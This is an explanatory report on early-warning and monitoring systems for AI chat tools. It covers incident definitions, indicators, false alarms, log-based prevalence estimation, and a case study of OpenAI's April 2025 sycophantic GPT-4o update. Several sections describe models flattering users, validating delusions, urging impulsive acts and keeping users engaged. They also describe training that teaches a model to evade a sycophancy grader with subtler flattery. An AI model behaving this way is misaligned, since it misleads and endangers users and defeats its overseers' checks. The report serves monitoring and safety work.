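# Early-warning and monitoring systems for AI chat tools: detecting trust, ethics and safety failures before they become systemic

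## What early warning means for AI chat tools

An early-warning system for AI chat tools is a set of measurements and procedures for detecting that a tool has begun to harm people, or is about to, early enough to limit the damage. An AI chat tool is a product that converses with people using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. General assistants such as ChatGPT are the best known, but companion apps and customer-service bots are also AI chat tools. The company that runs the tool, called its provider, holds the conversation logs.

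Early warning is well established in disaster management. *Early warning system*, a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes a combination of monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness that lets people act before a hazardous event. A river gauge measures one thing in one place, but the harm from a chat tool is scattered across private conversations. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. When a provider changes the model behind a tool that large, even a small shift in behaviour can reach everyone within days, but each user sees only their own conversations.

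A hypothetical chat service has 10 million weekly users, and its provider releases a new model version every month. Each user has five conversations a week, 50 million in all. In one conversation out of 10,000, the tool encourages someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine, which makes 5,000 such conversations a week. A new version then triples the rate, to 15,000 a week. If the fault were spread evenly across users, each would encounter it about once in 38 years before the change and about once in 13 years after it, so nobody could notice the difference from their own use. The provider could detect the increase within days if someone were monitoring the logs.

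Tests before release could miss the fault. A sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations with the new version has about a three-in-four chance of containing no instance of it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue more broadly in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that tests cannot fully predict a system's effects, because the risks depend on how people use it in the real world.

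### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They list four kinds:

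- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is defined the same way, except that the harm has not happened but "could plausibly" follow. Near misses, events that could have led to an incident, count as hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both main definitions unchanged in its 29 criteria for reporting incidents across countries.

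Suppose a model version recommends ten times the correct dose of a painkiller when users phrase the question in a certain way. That flaw is a hazard from the day of release. If a user gets this answer and a pharmacist happens to catch the error, the event is a near miss. If the user takes the dose and falls ill, it is an incident.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents more broadly than the OECD does, counting near misses as well as harm events. In their account, a hazard in the system becomes a "situation" when it meets an outside environment, and that situation can lead to either kind of incident. If one user is poisoned and forty others narrowly avoid it, the provider has had 41 incidents under their definition and one under the OECD's.

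Near misses are worth recording. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), its guide for the chemical industry, that often only chance separates a minor outcome from a catastrophic one. Mature high-risk industries therefore routinely monitor near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) surveyed existing practice and found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

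### Indicators and alarms

An indicator is a quantity tracked over time because it should rise or fall with a risk. One example is the share of conversations in which the tool agrees with a false statement. A signal is a change in an indicator, or a pattern in reports, that calls for investigation but does not yet prove a problem.

Leading indicators change before harm occurs, and lagging indicators change afterwards. HSE recommends one of each for every important safeguard, because too many firms relied on failure data and learned of a weakness only after something had gone wrong. At the invented service, the tool might, as a safeguard, give a crisis line's number to any user who mentions suicide. The leading indicator would be how often it does so in weekly test conversations, and the lagging indicator would be how many users or relatives report that it failed to.

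Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found three sorts of measure in the HSE guide: whether staff carry out checks on schedule, how often equipment fails a check, and how often it fails in use. He showed that the guide sorts these into leading and lagging in three inconsistent ways. He argues that a measure's value for judging how well an organisation manages safety depends on whether the events it counts are frequent enough to form a rate. One can count harm directly where it is common, but otherwise one has to count precursors, the more frequent events that come before it. A fatality rate can make sense for a whole industry but be useless at a single plant that goes years without a death.

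That rule suits chat tools well. If a harm affects one user in a million each week, and the cases are detected, the hypothetical service will have ten a week, and a lasting doubling will soon be noticeable. A companion app with 50,000 users will have about one case every 20 weeks. Its provider needs to track something more common, perhaps conversations in which the tool discourages a user from seeing friends. Hopkins adds that companies should still follow up unusual one-off events, which can be warnings even when they are too rare or ill-defined to serve as indicators.

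Counts also mean little without exposure, the amount of opportunity there was for harm. For wrong doses, exposure is the number of conversations about doses, say 200,000 of the invented service's 50 million a week. Exposure can grow quickly. ChatGPT went from 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to OpenAI figures relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. A harm that affected a constant share of users would have produced a third more cases with no change in the model. Prevalence is the share of users or conversations that show a given condition in a given period. If 0.1% of the invented service's users show signs of dependence on the tool in one week, that is 10,000 people.

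Detection delay is the time between when a problem starts and when someone recognises it. In the medicine example, the new version adds 10,000 bad conversations a week, so a three-week delay results in 30,000 more bad conversations. If the delay is longer than a month, the next version will have replaced the faulty one, and investigators must also work out which version did what.

A false alarm is a signal with no real problem behind it, such as a jump in complaints after one user's post goes viral. A missed alarm is a real problem that sets off no signal, such as the tool giving worse advice to people who write in broken English when none of them complain. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose the provider checks 40 indicators a week with a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20. Staff will face about two false alarms a week and may well stop reading them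 carefully. A test that gives a false alarm one time in 1,000 would cut this to about two a year, but it would miss more of the small, real changes. Sidhu and colleagues expect balancing the two errors to get harder as AI systems and their monitors grow.

### Three routes to a systemic failure

A failure is systemic when it comes from a shared cause and recurs across many users, products or institutions. This happens most directly when many products use the same model. If a bank's service bot, a homework helper and a companion app all use one model, a fault in it appears in all three. Stein and colleagues give the example of recruitment, where a few AI systems that screen CVs for many companies might lead those companies to discriminate in the same way.

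Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects a good applicant one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject her about once in 3,000 cases, but if they all use one model that gives the same result every time, this will happen once in five. Shared models also make the fault harder to find, because each company sees only part of the evidence.

Small harms can also accumulate, and Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" partly so that several smaller incidents together could count as a serious one. But someone who relies on a companion app a little more each week, and sees friends a little less, has no single incident to report. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems how to decide when such an incident begins and ends and how to count harm that one model spreads over many people. Continuing low-level harm like this needs its own thresholds. Gradual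 change is also hard to detect by comparing each version with the previous one. If each monthly version of the invented service flatters users 2% more often than the last, every release looks much like the one before, but after a year the rate is up 27%. The provider will see the increase only if it compares each version with a fixed starting point.

Institutions can come to rely on a faulty tool. A clinic that uses a chat tool to sort patients' messages may at first have a nurse check the results, then move the nurse to other work because the tool seems reliable. After that, nobody records its mistakes, and switching it off would put patients at risk. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on AI use by sector, to spot over-reliance in critical services. They also suggest collecting figures on downtime, which does more damage as reliance grows. They present over-reliance,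 like the CV example, as something monitoring could find, and do not measure how often it occurs.

### Trust, ethical and safety failures

Safety failures end in injury, self-harm or violence. They are rare, and reports of them often come from outside the conversation, from relatives, doctors or courts.

Ethical failures include unfairness, manipulation and breaches of privacy. Unfairness is rarely visible in a single conversation. A user who gets a vague answer about a loan cannot know that people with other names got a better one, so the provider has to compare the answers that different groups receive.

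In a trust failure, people rely on the tool more or less than its accuracy justifies. They might file a legal argument built on cases the tool invented, or ignore its correct advice to go to hospital. Detecting this requires measuring how often the tool is right and how often people act on what it tells them, but conversation logs rarely show what a user did next.

The OECD's list of harms covers safety failures and many ethical ones, but not misplaced trust. Misplaced trust counts as a hazard when it could plausibly lead to a listed harm, and as part of an incident once it does, so a provider that watches only for incidents will learn of trust failures late. Psychological harm is on the list but is hard to count, as *Name it to tame it*, an OECD.AI explainer, acknowledges.

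One fault can cause failures of trust, ethics and safety. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, was the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT. A tool that praises a user's delusion as an insight gains trust it has not earned, exploits the user's wish for approval and may put the user in danger.

### The chain of parts

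An early-warning system needs six parts, and each depends on the ones before it. The table follows the medicine fault through them.

| Part | At the invented service | If it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose indicators | Track the share of conversations about medicines in which the tool urges someone to stop taking one | Nobody measures the fault, however good the logs are |
| Collect data | Sample conversations every day and take in users' reports | The sample omits voice conversations, where the fault is worst |
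| Test for change | Compare the share with its level under earlier versions | A real tripling passes for ordinary variation |
| Apply a threshold | Set in advance the value at which the finding must go to someone who can withdraw the version | An analyst sees the rise and has no duty to tell anyone |
| Respond | Restore the previous version and warn the users affected | The alarm goes off and the harm continues |
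| Share what was learned | Tell other providers and the authorities | Another company releases the same fault a month later |

The first five parts work in series, so their chances of success multiply. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a real problem leads to a response 59% of the time. A perfect test for change would raise that only to 66%. If the response instead works only 10% of the time, the figure falls below 7%, and better measurement cannot raise it above 10%.

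Disaster agencies have reached the same view from experience with storms and floods. UNDRR warns that failure in one component, or poor coordination between components, could make the whole system fail. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) considers a warning system effective only when people act on its warnings. Stein and colleagues report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it connects to standard corrective actions.

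When one detection channel misses many problems, adding a second helps. If log analysis catches 60% of problems and user reports independently catch 40%, together they catch 76%. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The share may well be higher for chat tools, because failures such as flattery don't trigger error messages.

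HSE also observes that most systems deteriorate over time, often to the surprise of managers who believed their controls were working. The last of its six steps is to review the indicators and their limits regularly. With a new model every month, an indicator that suited the March version may miss failures in the October version.

A provider can fix its own fault without telling anyone, so sharing is left out of the multiplication. If it tells no one, other companies have to discover the same fault through their own users or through public incident databases, which depend heavily on what the press reports.

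## Choosing indicators, and how ChatGPT's April 2025 update passed its checks

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. On 2 May the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update had passed its review.

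### Four checks and a decision

OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations score the model's replies to fixed sets of prompts, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The April results generally looked good.
- In spot checks, experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off.
- Safety evaluations look mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and also test answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The update was among the candidates that scored best on safety and intelligence, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.
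- In a small A/B test, a few users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with other users'. The testers preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

None of the four tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

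The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, inferring from OpenAI's description, that reinforcement learning with several rewards optimizes the simplest one, and that a model predicting thumbs-up clicks probably gave high scores too easily.

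OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It launched the update because users in the A/B tests had liked the model, and later admitted that this was the wrong call. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account (2025), thinks the company's biggest mistake was overriding its experts on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

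The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Staff spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback while users complained in public. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear. Late that night, as a quick partial fix, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation. On Monday the 28th it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

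That is fast, but the flattery was crude enough for people to laugh at. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March he was already getting puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that compared the April version only with the March one would have understated how far ChatGPT had drifted toward sycophancy.

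### Why approval could not give the warning

Ratings and return visits did respond to the fault. They went up, and OpenAI took that as good news.

Experiments have since found the same pattern. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A provider that tracked only quality ratings, trust and intended use would have recorded improvements in all three. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in total,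 and find that a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to make amends.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real ratings, after classifying more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have already adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average where users had acted on the tool's advice or judgement in ways they often came to regret. Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations lower only once they have noticed the harm. A rise in thumbs-down is worth investigating, but monitoring teams should not take a rise in thumbs-up as proof that the tool is safe.

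A small A/B test can reveal a change in sycophancy if someone scores the replies for it, so more data would not have helped OpenAI much. Suppose the invented service gives a new version to 1% of its users for a week and collects about 500,000 conversations. If the share of sycophantic replies rises from 10% to 12%, scoring 5,000 random replies from each version is enough to show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

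Removing the thumbs-up reward may not remove the sycophancy, either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to ChatGPT. It also fits OpenAI's account that the new signal strengthened an existing tendency. A provider that scores its model after every training stage can see where the tendency arises.

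### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI's later safety reports include the new measurements. In August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying ones. In October, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and says that replies falling short of its standards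 in sensitive conversations dropped by 65–80%.

For the next version, GPT-5.1, OpenAI also measured undesired replies in sensitive conversations during A/B testing. The faster of the two GPT-5.1 models did better than the August version of GPT-5 on mental health and emotional reliance but slightly worse than the October version, so publishing only the August comparison would have hidden the decline.

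It is harder to tell whether poor behaviour now blocks launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite those small declines. They may well have been acceptable, but that is hard to judge from scores without a stated limit. Commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

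### Seven kinds of indicator

The table lists what a provider could track besides approval and use. The lead times are rough judgements based on how each harm tends to develop.

| Indicator | Measurement | Likely lead time | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score | Count test conversations in which the tool drops a right answer or endorses a bad plan | Available before launch; weeks or months ahead of serious harm | Training teaches the model to pass the test; graders mistake warmth for flattery |
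| Emotional dependence | Give a volunteer panel the same questionnaire every month; look for signs in conversations | Weeks or months | Lonely people may use the tool more in the first place |
| Wrong answers that users accept | Give a panel tasks with planted errors | Days to months before a costly mistake | Blanket warnings lower it, but also put people off right answers |
| Correct answers that users reject | Use the same tasks | Short where the advice is urgent | A more confident tone lowers it, but also sells wrong answers |
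| Gaps between languages or groups | Send the same request with only the language, dialect or name changed | Available before launch; often months ahead of complaints | Averages hide small groups; a gap also closes if everyone gets worse answers |
| Privacy leaks | Plant invented personal details in test accounts and look for them in other accounts' replies | None for the first victim; days or weeks before many leaks | The tool refuses blunt requests but gives way to indirect ones |
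| Manipulation | Have test users try to leave, cancel or decide for themselves, and see what the tool does | Weeks | The wording gets milder while the effect stays the same |

### Sycophancy scores and how to game them

Different tests of sycophancy can give opposite results. Yang and colleagues used three. The first measures how often a model abandons correct answers to mathematical and medical questions in the face of increasingly forceful objections. Abandoning a wrong answer doesn't count against the model, so it isn't penalized for accepting a correction. The second measures whether a model sides with users on matters of opinion after reading a description of their background and beliefs. The third, ELEPHANT, measures "social sycophancy" in advice, such as accepting a user's questionable premise or avoiding direct guidance. Between supervised fine-tuning and its final version, a model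 called Tülu 3 improved by 5.2 points on the first test and got worse by 8.7 points on the second.

Part of ELEPHANT uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster at fault, and found that the models cleared the poster 51% of the time on average. The forum's verdict is a rough standard that reflects American norms, but it is fixed, so it can be used to compare versions of a model.

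Test results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same 1,000 prompts to models through their chat interfaces and through the API, which software developers use. As its title indicates, the rates differed, so a provider should test the product its users see. The wording of prompts is another source of error. *SyPS* (2026) ran nine open models on every test item under several versions of the prompt to measure how much the scores depended on wording. A provider that uses only one wording cannot tell a small change in the model from an effect of the phrasing.

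Human raters can check automated scores. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire, validated with 877 people, for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is in a conversation. However, higher sycophancy ratings consistently went with higher perceived empathy. A provider that lowers its chatbot's sycophancy score may therefore also make it colder, and rewarding warmth may increase flattery.

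Averages can also hide where the problem is. Anthropic's sycophancy classifier checks whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit and speaks frankly. According to a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality.

A score becomes easier to game once it influences training. OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The fall in sycophancy in live traffic shows that the improvement was not limited to a fixed set of test prompts, but it does not rule out flattery that the grader cannot recognise. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries that training against obvious sycophancy will eventually produce subtler sycophancy that users do not notice, though he considers the reduction a large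 improvement for now.

The invented service could guard against this by keeping some test conversations and a panel of human raters out of training. If the automated score falls from 10% to 4% while the raters' figure falls only from 10% to 9%, the model has mostly learned to avoid what the automated grader flags. The provider should also retire tests that have become too easy. OpenAI planned to stop publishing its older test of banned content because recent models passed it almost perfectly and it no longer showed small changes.

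### Trust that stays level while judgement gets worse

Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers from an AI system, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Under-reliance gets less study but can do as much harm, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026).

Suppose the invented service shows a volunteer panel 1,000 answers in March and another 1,000 in October. Each time, 800 are right and 200 are wrong.

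| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 800 | 720 (90%) | 640 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 200 | 80 (40%) | 160 (80%) |
| All answers accepted, of 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

In October, average trust is the same as in March, but the panel accepts twice as many wrong answers and rejects twice as many right ones. Its members could often tell right answers from wrong ones in March, but now they accept both at the same rate.

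A more accurate model can hide the same decline. If the October version were right 90% of the time, the panel would see only 100 wrong answers and accept 80 of them, as many as in March. The number of accepted wrong answers would stay at 80 until a later version slipped back to 80% accuracy, when it would double to 160. The acceptance rate for wrong answers would have revealed the decline months earlier.

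People in experiments come closer to the October pattern than to the March one. For *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using reasoning questions and an AI assistant that followed hidden instructions to answer correctly or incorrectly at random. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* quotes Orland as putting the figure for wrong answers at 73.2% across all three experiments. At rates of 93% and 80%, the panel would accept 744 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so the share of errors would fall only from 20% of the answers it saw to about 18% of those it accepted. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more deferred to it more.

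Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they count differently. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. The AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer had been right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. Shaw and Nave's 80% is instead a share of wrong AI answers. Over-reliance rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, which is worrying if people check one chat tool against another that runs on the same model.

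The measurement is more informative if users give their own answer before they see the tool's. When a user and the tool agree, the user may have followed the tool or may have known the answer already. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, warns against using agreement alone for this reason. The invented service could ask its panel to answer, show them the tool's answer, and let them revise. Panel members would have to consent to planted errors and get the corrections afterwards. The provider should report how often they accept correct answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones. If it tracked only the wrong answers accepted, it could improve its score by adding "I may be mistaken" to every reply, which would also put people off good advice.

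### Measuring dependence

Heavy use alone is a poor measure of dependence, since someone may spend hours a day with a tool for work. Researchers therefore ask people directly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a four-week randomised study of 981 participants by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5 and loneliness from 1 to 4.

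*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people, after adjustment for their starting scores. The regression coefficient for daily time was 0.10 for dependence and 0.03 for loneliness. Loneliness fell slightly across the study after adjustment for usage time, so a provider that tracked only the average could have missed the worse outcomes among heavy users.

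The study cannot show that heavy use caused dependence, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation but not how long people spent using it. People who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the overall fall in loneliness could reflect holidays or the season. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is stronger in that respect because it assigned people to three weeks of either the companion app Replika or word games, then checked four weeks later who was still using them. A provider could use the same comparison to see whether people return to a companion more persistently than to an ordinary pastime.

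Conversations offer earlier but less certain signs of dependence. In conversations that showed reliance, Sharma and colleagues found users who consulted Claude compulsively, dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, told Claude that only it understood them, and worried about message limits. The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow how one person's reliance grew over weeks. If a panel of users shared their conversations and also filled in a monthly questionnaire, researchers could learn which of these signs come before a rise in dependence.

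Usage targets are easy to game. Suppose a provider promises shorter sessions and adds reminders to take a break. A user who had one 60-minute session a day now has four 15-minute sessions. Average session length has fallen by 75%, but the total time spent with the tool is unchanged.

### Group gaps, privacy leaks and manipulation

Unequal treatment is hard to see in overall figures. Suppose 5% of the invented service's users write in a language for which the error rate is 20% instead of 10%. The overall rate rises only to 10.5%, which could pass for ordinary variation. Testing matched requests in each language would reveal the gap before launch. The provider should publish each group's error rate as well as the gap, because the gap would also be zero if a release made answers equally bad for every group.

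Privacy leaks are rare, so a test can easily miss them. If 10,000 test conversations produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). At 50 million conversations a week, that rate would mean 15,000 leaks a week. The provider needs larger tests, and should concentrate them on features such as memory and shared documents, where one person's details are most likely to reach another.

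Manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion, since urging someone to see a doctor is also an attempt to change their mind. Counting guilt-laden phrases is a start, but training can remove the phrases without removing the pressure, so it is better to measure what people do. The staff who thought the April update felt off had found it too eager to keep conversations going. The invented service could ask a panel at the start of each session how long they want to spend, and record how often they stay longer. An update like April's would probably raise that figure, though the extra minutes would look like success on a usage dashboard.

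## Measuring risk in conversation logs

A provider has to look at its logs to estimate how many of its users are in trouble in a given week, because test conversations and volunteer panels don't show this. Turning logs into a rate takes six steps: define the condition, sample conversations, classify them with a model, check the model against human raters, correct for the model's errors, and compare the results over time.

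### Defining the condition and drawing a sample

A definition has to be clear enough that two readers applying it to the same conversation will agree. Sharma and colleagues wrote four-level scales, from none to severe, for their study of Claude conversations. On the scale for "reality distortion potential", failing to correct a mistaken statistic rates as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or fabricating information as severe. The classifier also needs an option to report no problem. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will name one, however small.

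The rate also depends on whether it is measured per user or per conversation. Each user of the invented service has five conversations a week, so if 1% of users each have one conversation about suicide that week, 0.2% of conversations are about suicide.

The provider then draws a random sample. If one conversation in 1,000 meets the definition, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 100 cases, and the estimate will have a margin of error of about 20%. Halving that margin takes four times as many conversations.

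A cheaper way to gain precision is to sample suspicious items more often, then give them less weight in the estimate to compensate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses this method to estimate every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A rough risk score affects how likely each item is to be sampled, but doesn't determine whether the item breaks the rules.

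Suppose a similar score marks 1 million of the invented service's 50 million weekly conversations as high-risk. The provider samples 50,000 of them and 50,000 of the rest, and finds 2,000 cases in the high-risk sample and 10 in the other. Each high-risk case represents 20 conversations and each of the others represents 980, so the estimated total is 40,000 plus 9,800, or 49,800 cases, which is about 0.1% of all conversations. With the same amount of labelling, the margin of error falls from 20% to about 13%. A provider that looked only at the high-risk group would miss about a fifth of the cases.

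Sharma and colleagues accepted some missed cases to save money. They had a small model discard conversations that seemed irrelevant before a larger one rated the rest. When they ran both models on 5,000 conversations, the small one discarded about 12% of those the larger one rated moderate or severe.

### Classifying and checking

A language model reads each sampled conversation alongside the written definition and returns a label, usually with a short reason. At Pinterest, this was about 15 times faster than human review and cost more than 90% less, so the company can measure daily.

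Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of everything else that it doesn't flag, so the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The provider estimates both by having people label some of the same material. Pinterest compares its model with the majority vote of three human labels before it launches a measure, and keeps checking random subsamples afterwards.

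When a condition is rare, specificity matters most and is hard to establish. Even if the model flags none of 3,000 conversations that experts judged harmless, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues point out that when the false-positive rate and the true prevalence are both 0.1%, about half of all detections are false.

### Why a flag says little about one person

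Suppose 0.15% of the invented service's 10 million users, or 15,000 people, are at risk of suicide in a given week. The provider runs a classifier with 90% sensitivity on all 10 million. The table compares the results at two levels of specificity.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk and flagged | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Users at risk and missed | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Users not at risk but flagged | 99,850 | 9,985 |
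| All flags | 113,350 | 23,485 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

A classifier that correctly clears 99% of users who are not at risk can still be wrong about 88% of the users it flags, because users who are not at risk far outnumber those who are.

The provider can still track the rate of users at risk. If their number doubled to 30,000, the weekly flags would rise from 113,350 to 126,700. Chance alone would move the total by only a few hundred, so the provider would see the change clearly if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. The number of false flags would then be roughly constant, and the provider could subtract it from the total.

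Knowing the overall rate of false flags doesn't reveal whether a particular person's flag is false. Reviewing all 113,350 flags at five minutes each would take about 9,400 hours a week, or about 236 full-time reviewers. If false flags fell on people at random each week, about 41% of users who were never at risk would get at least one within a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, such as novelists who write about suicide and nurses who ask about overdoses.

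Checking the flags with a second classifier would reduce false alarms. If that classifier had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity and made its errors independently of the first, 92% of the remaining flags would be correct, but it would miss another 1,350 people at risk. Two language models are unlikely to make independent errors, since both could mistake a dark chapter of a novel for a sign of real risk.

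A provider can accept more false flags when the action they trigger does less harm. Showing a crisis line's number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. Wrongly locking an account does more, and wrongly referring a user to the police may do a great deal.

### Correcting the rate and comparing versions

The total number of flags is made up of real cases that the classifier caught and other users whom it flagged by mistake. If the provider knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

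true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With 99% specificity, the classifier flagged 1.1335% of users. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.1335%, and dividing that by 0.89 gives the true rate of 0.15%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula for epidemiology in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

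The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. With the same flags, the corrected estimate of users at risk would be 0.04% if the classifier's specificity were 98.9%, and 0.26% if it were 99.1%. The provider would need people to check about 38,000 users to estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Improving the classifier is therefore more useful than refining the correction. Pinterest normally reports its uncorrected figure and applies the formula once the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Because false positives inflate the measured rate of rare events, its staff also relabel the same sample after a sudden rise and send the most influential cases to experts before accepting the rise as real.

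Comparing model versions is even riskier, because a grader's error rates can differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined the effect of measuring those rates on one model and reusing them for another. In a test with biology questions, the reused rates made the better of two models look worse, and the result appeared highly certain. This happened because one model's answers were much harder for the grader to judge than the other's.

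The same thing could happen at the invented service. Suppose a new version cuts the true rate from 0.15% to 0.10%, but also talks about feelings more often, which lowers the classifier's specificity from 99% to 98.9%. The classifier now flags 1.189% of users. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 0.21%, so the dashboard shows risk rising by about 40% when it has fallen by a third.

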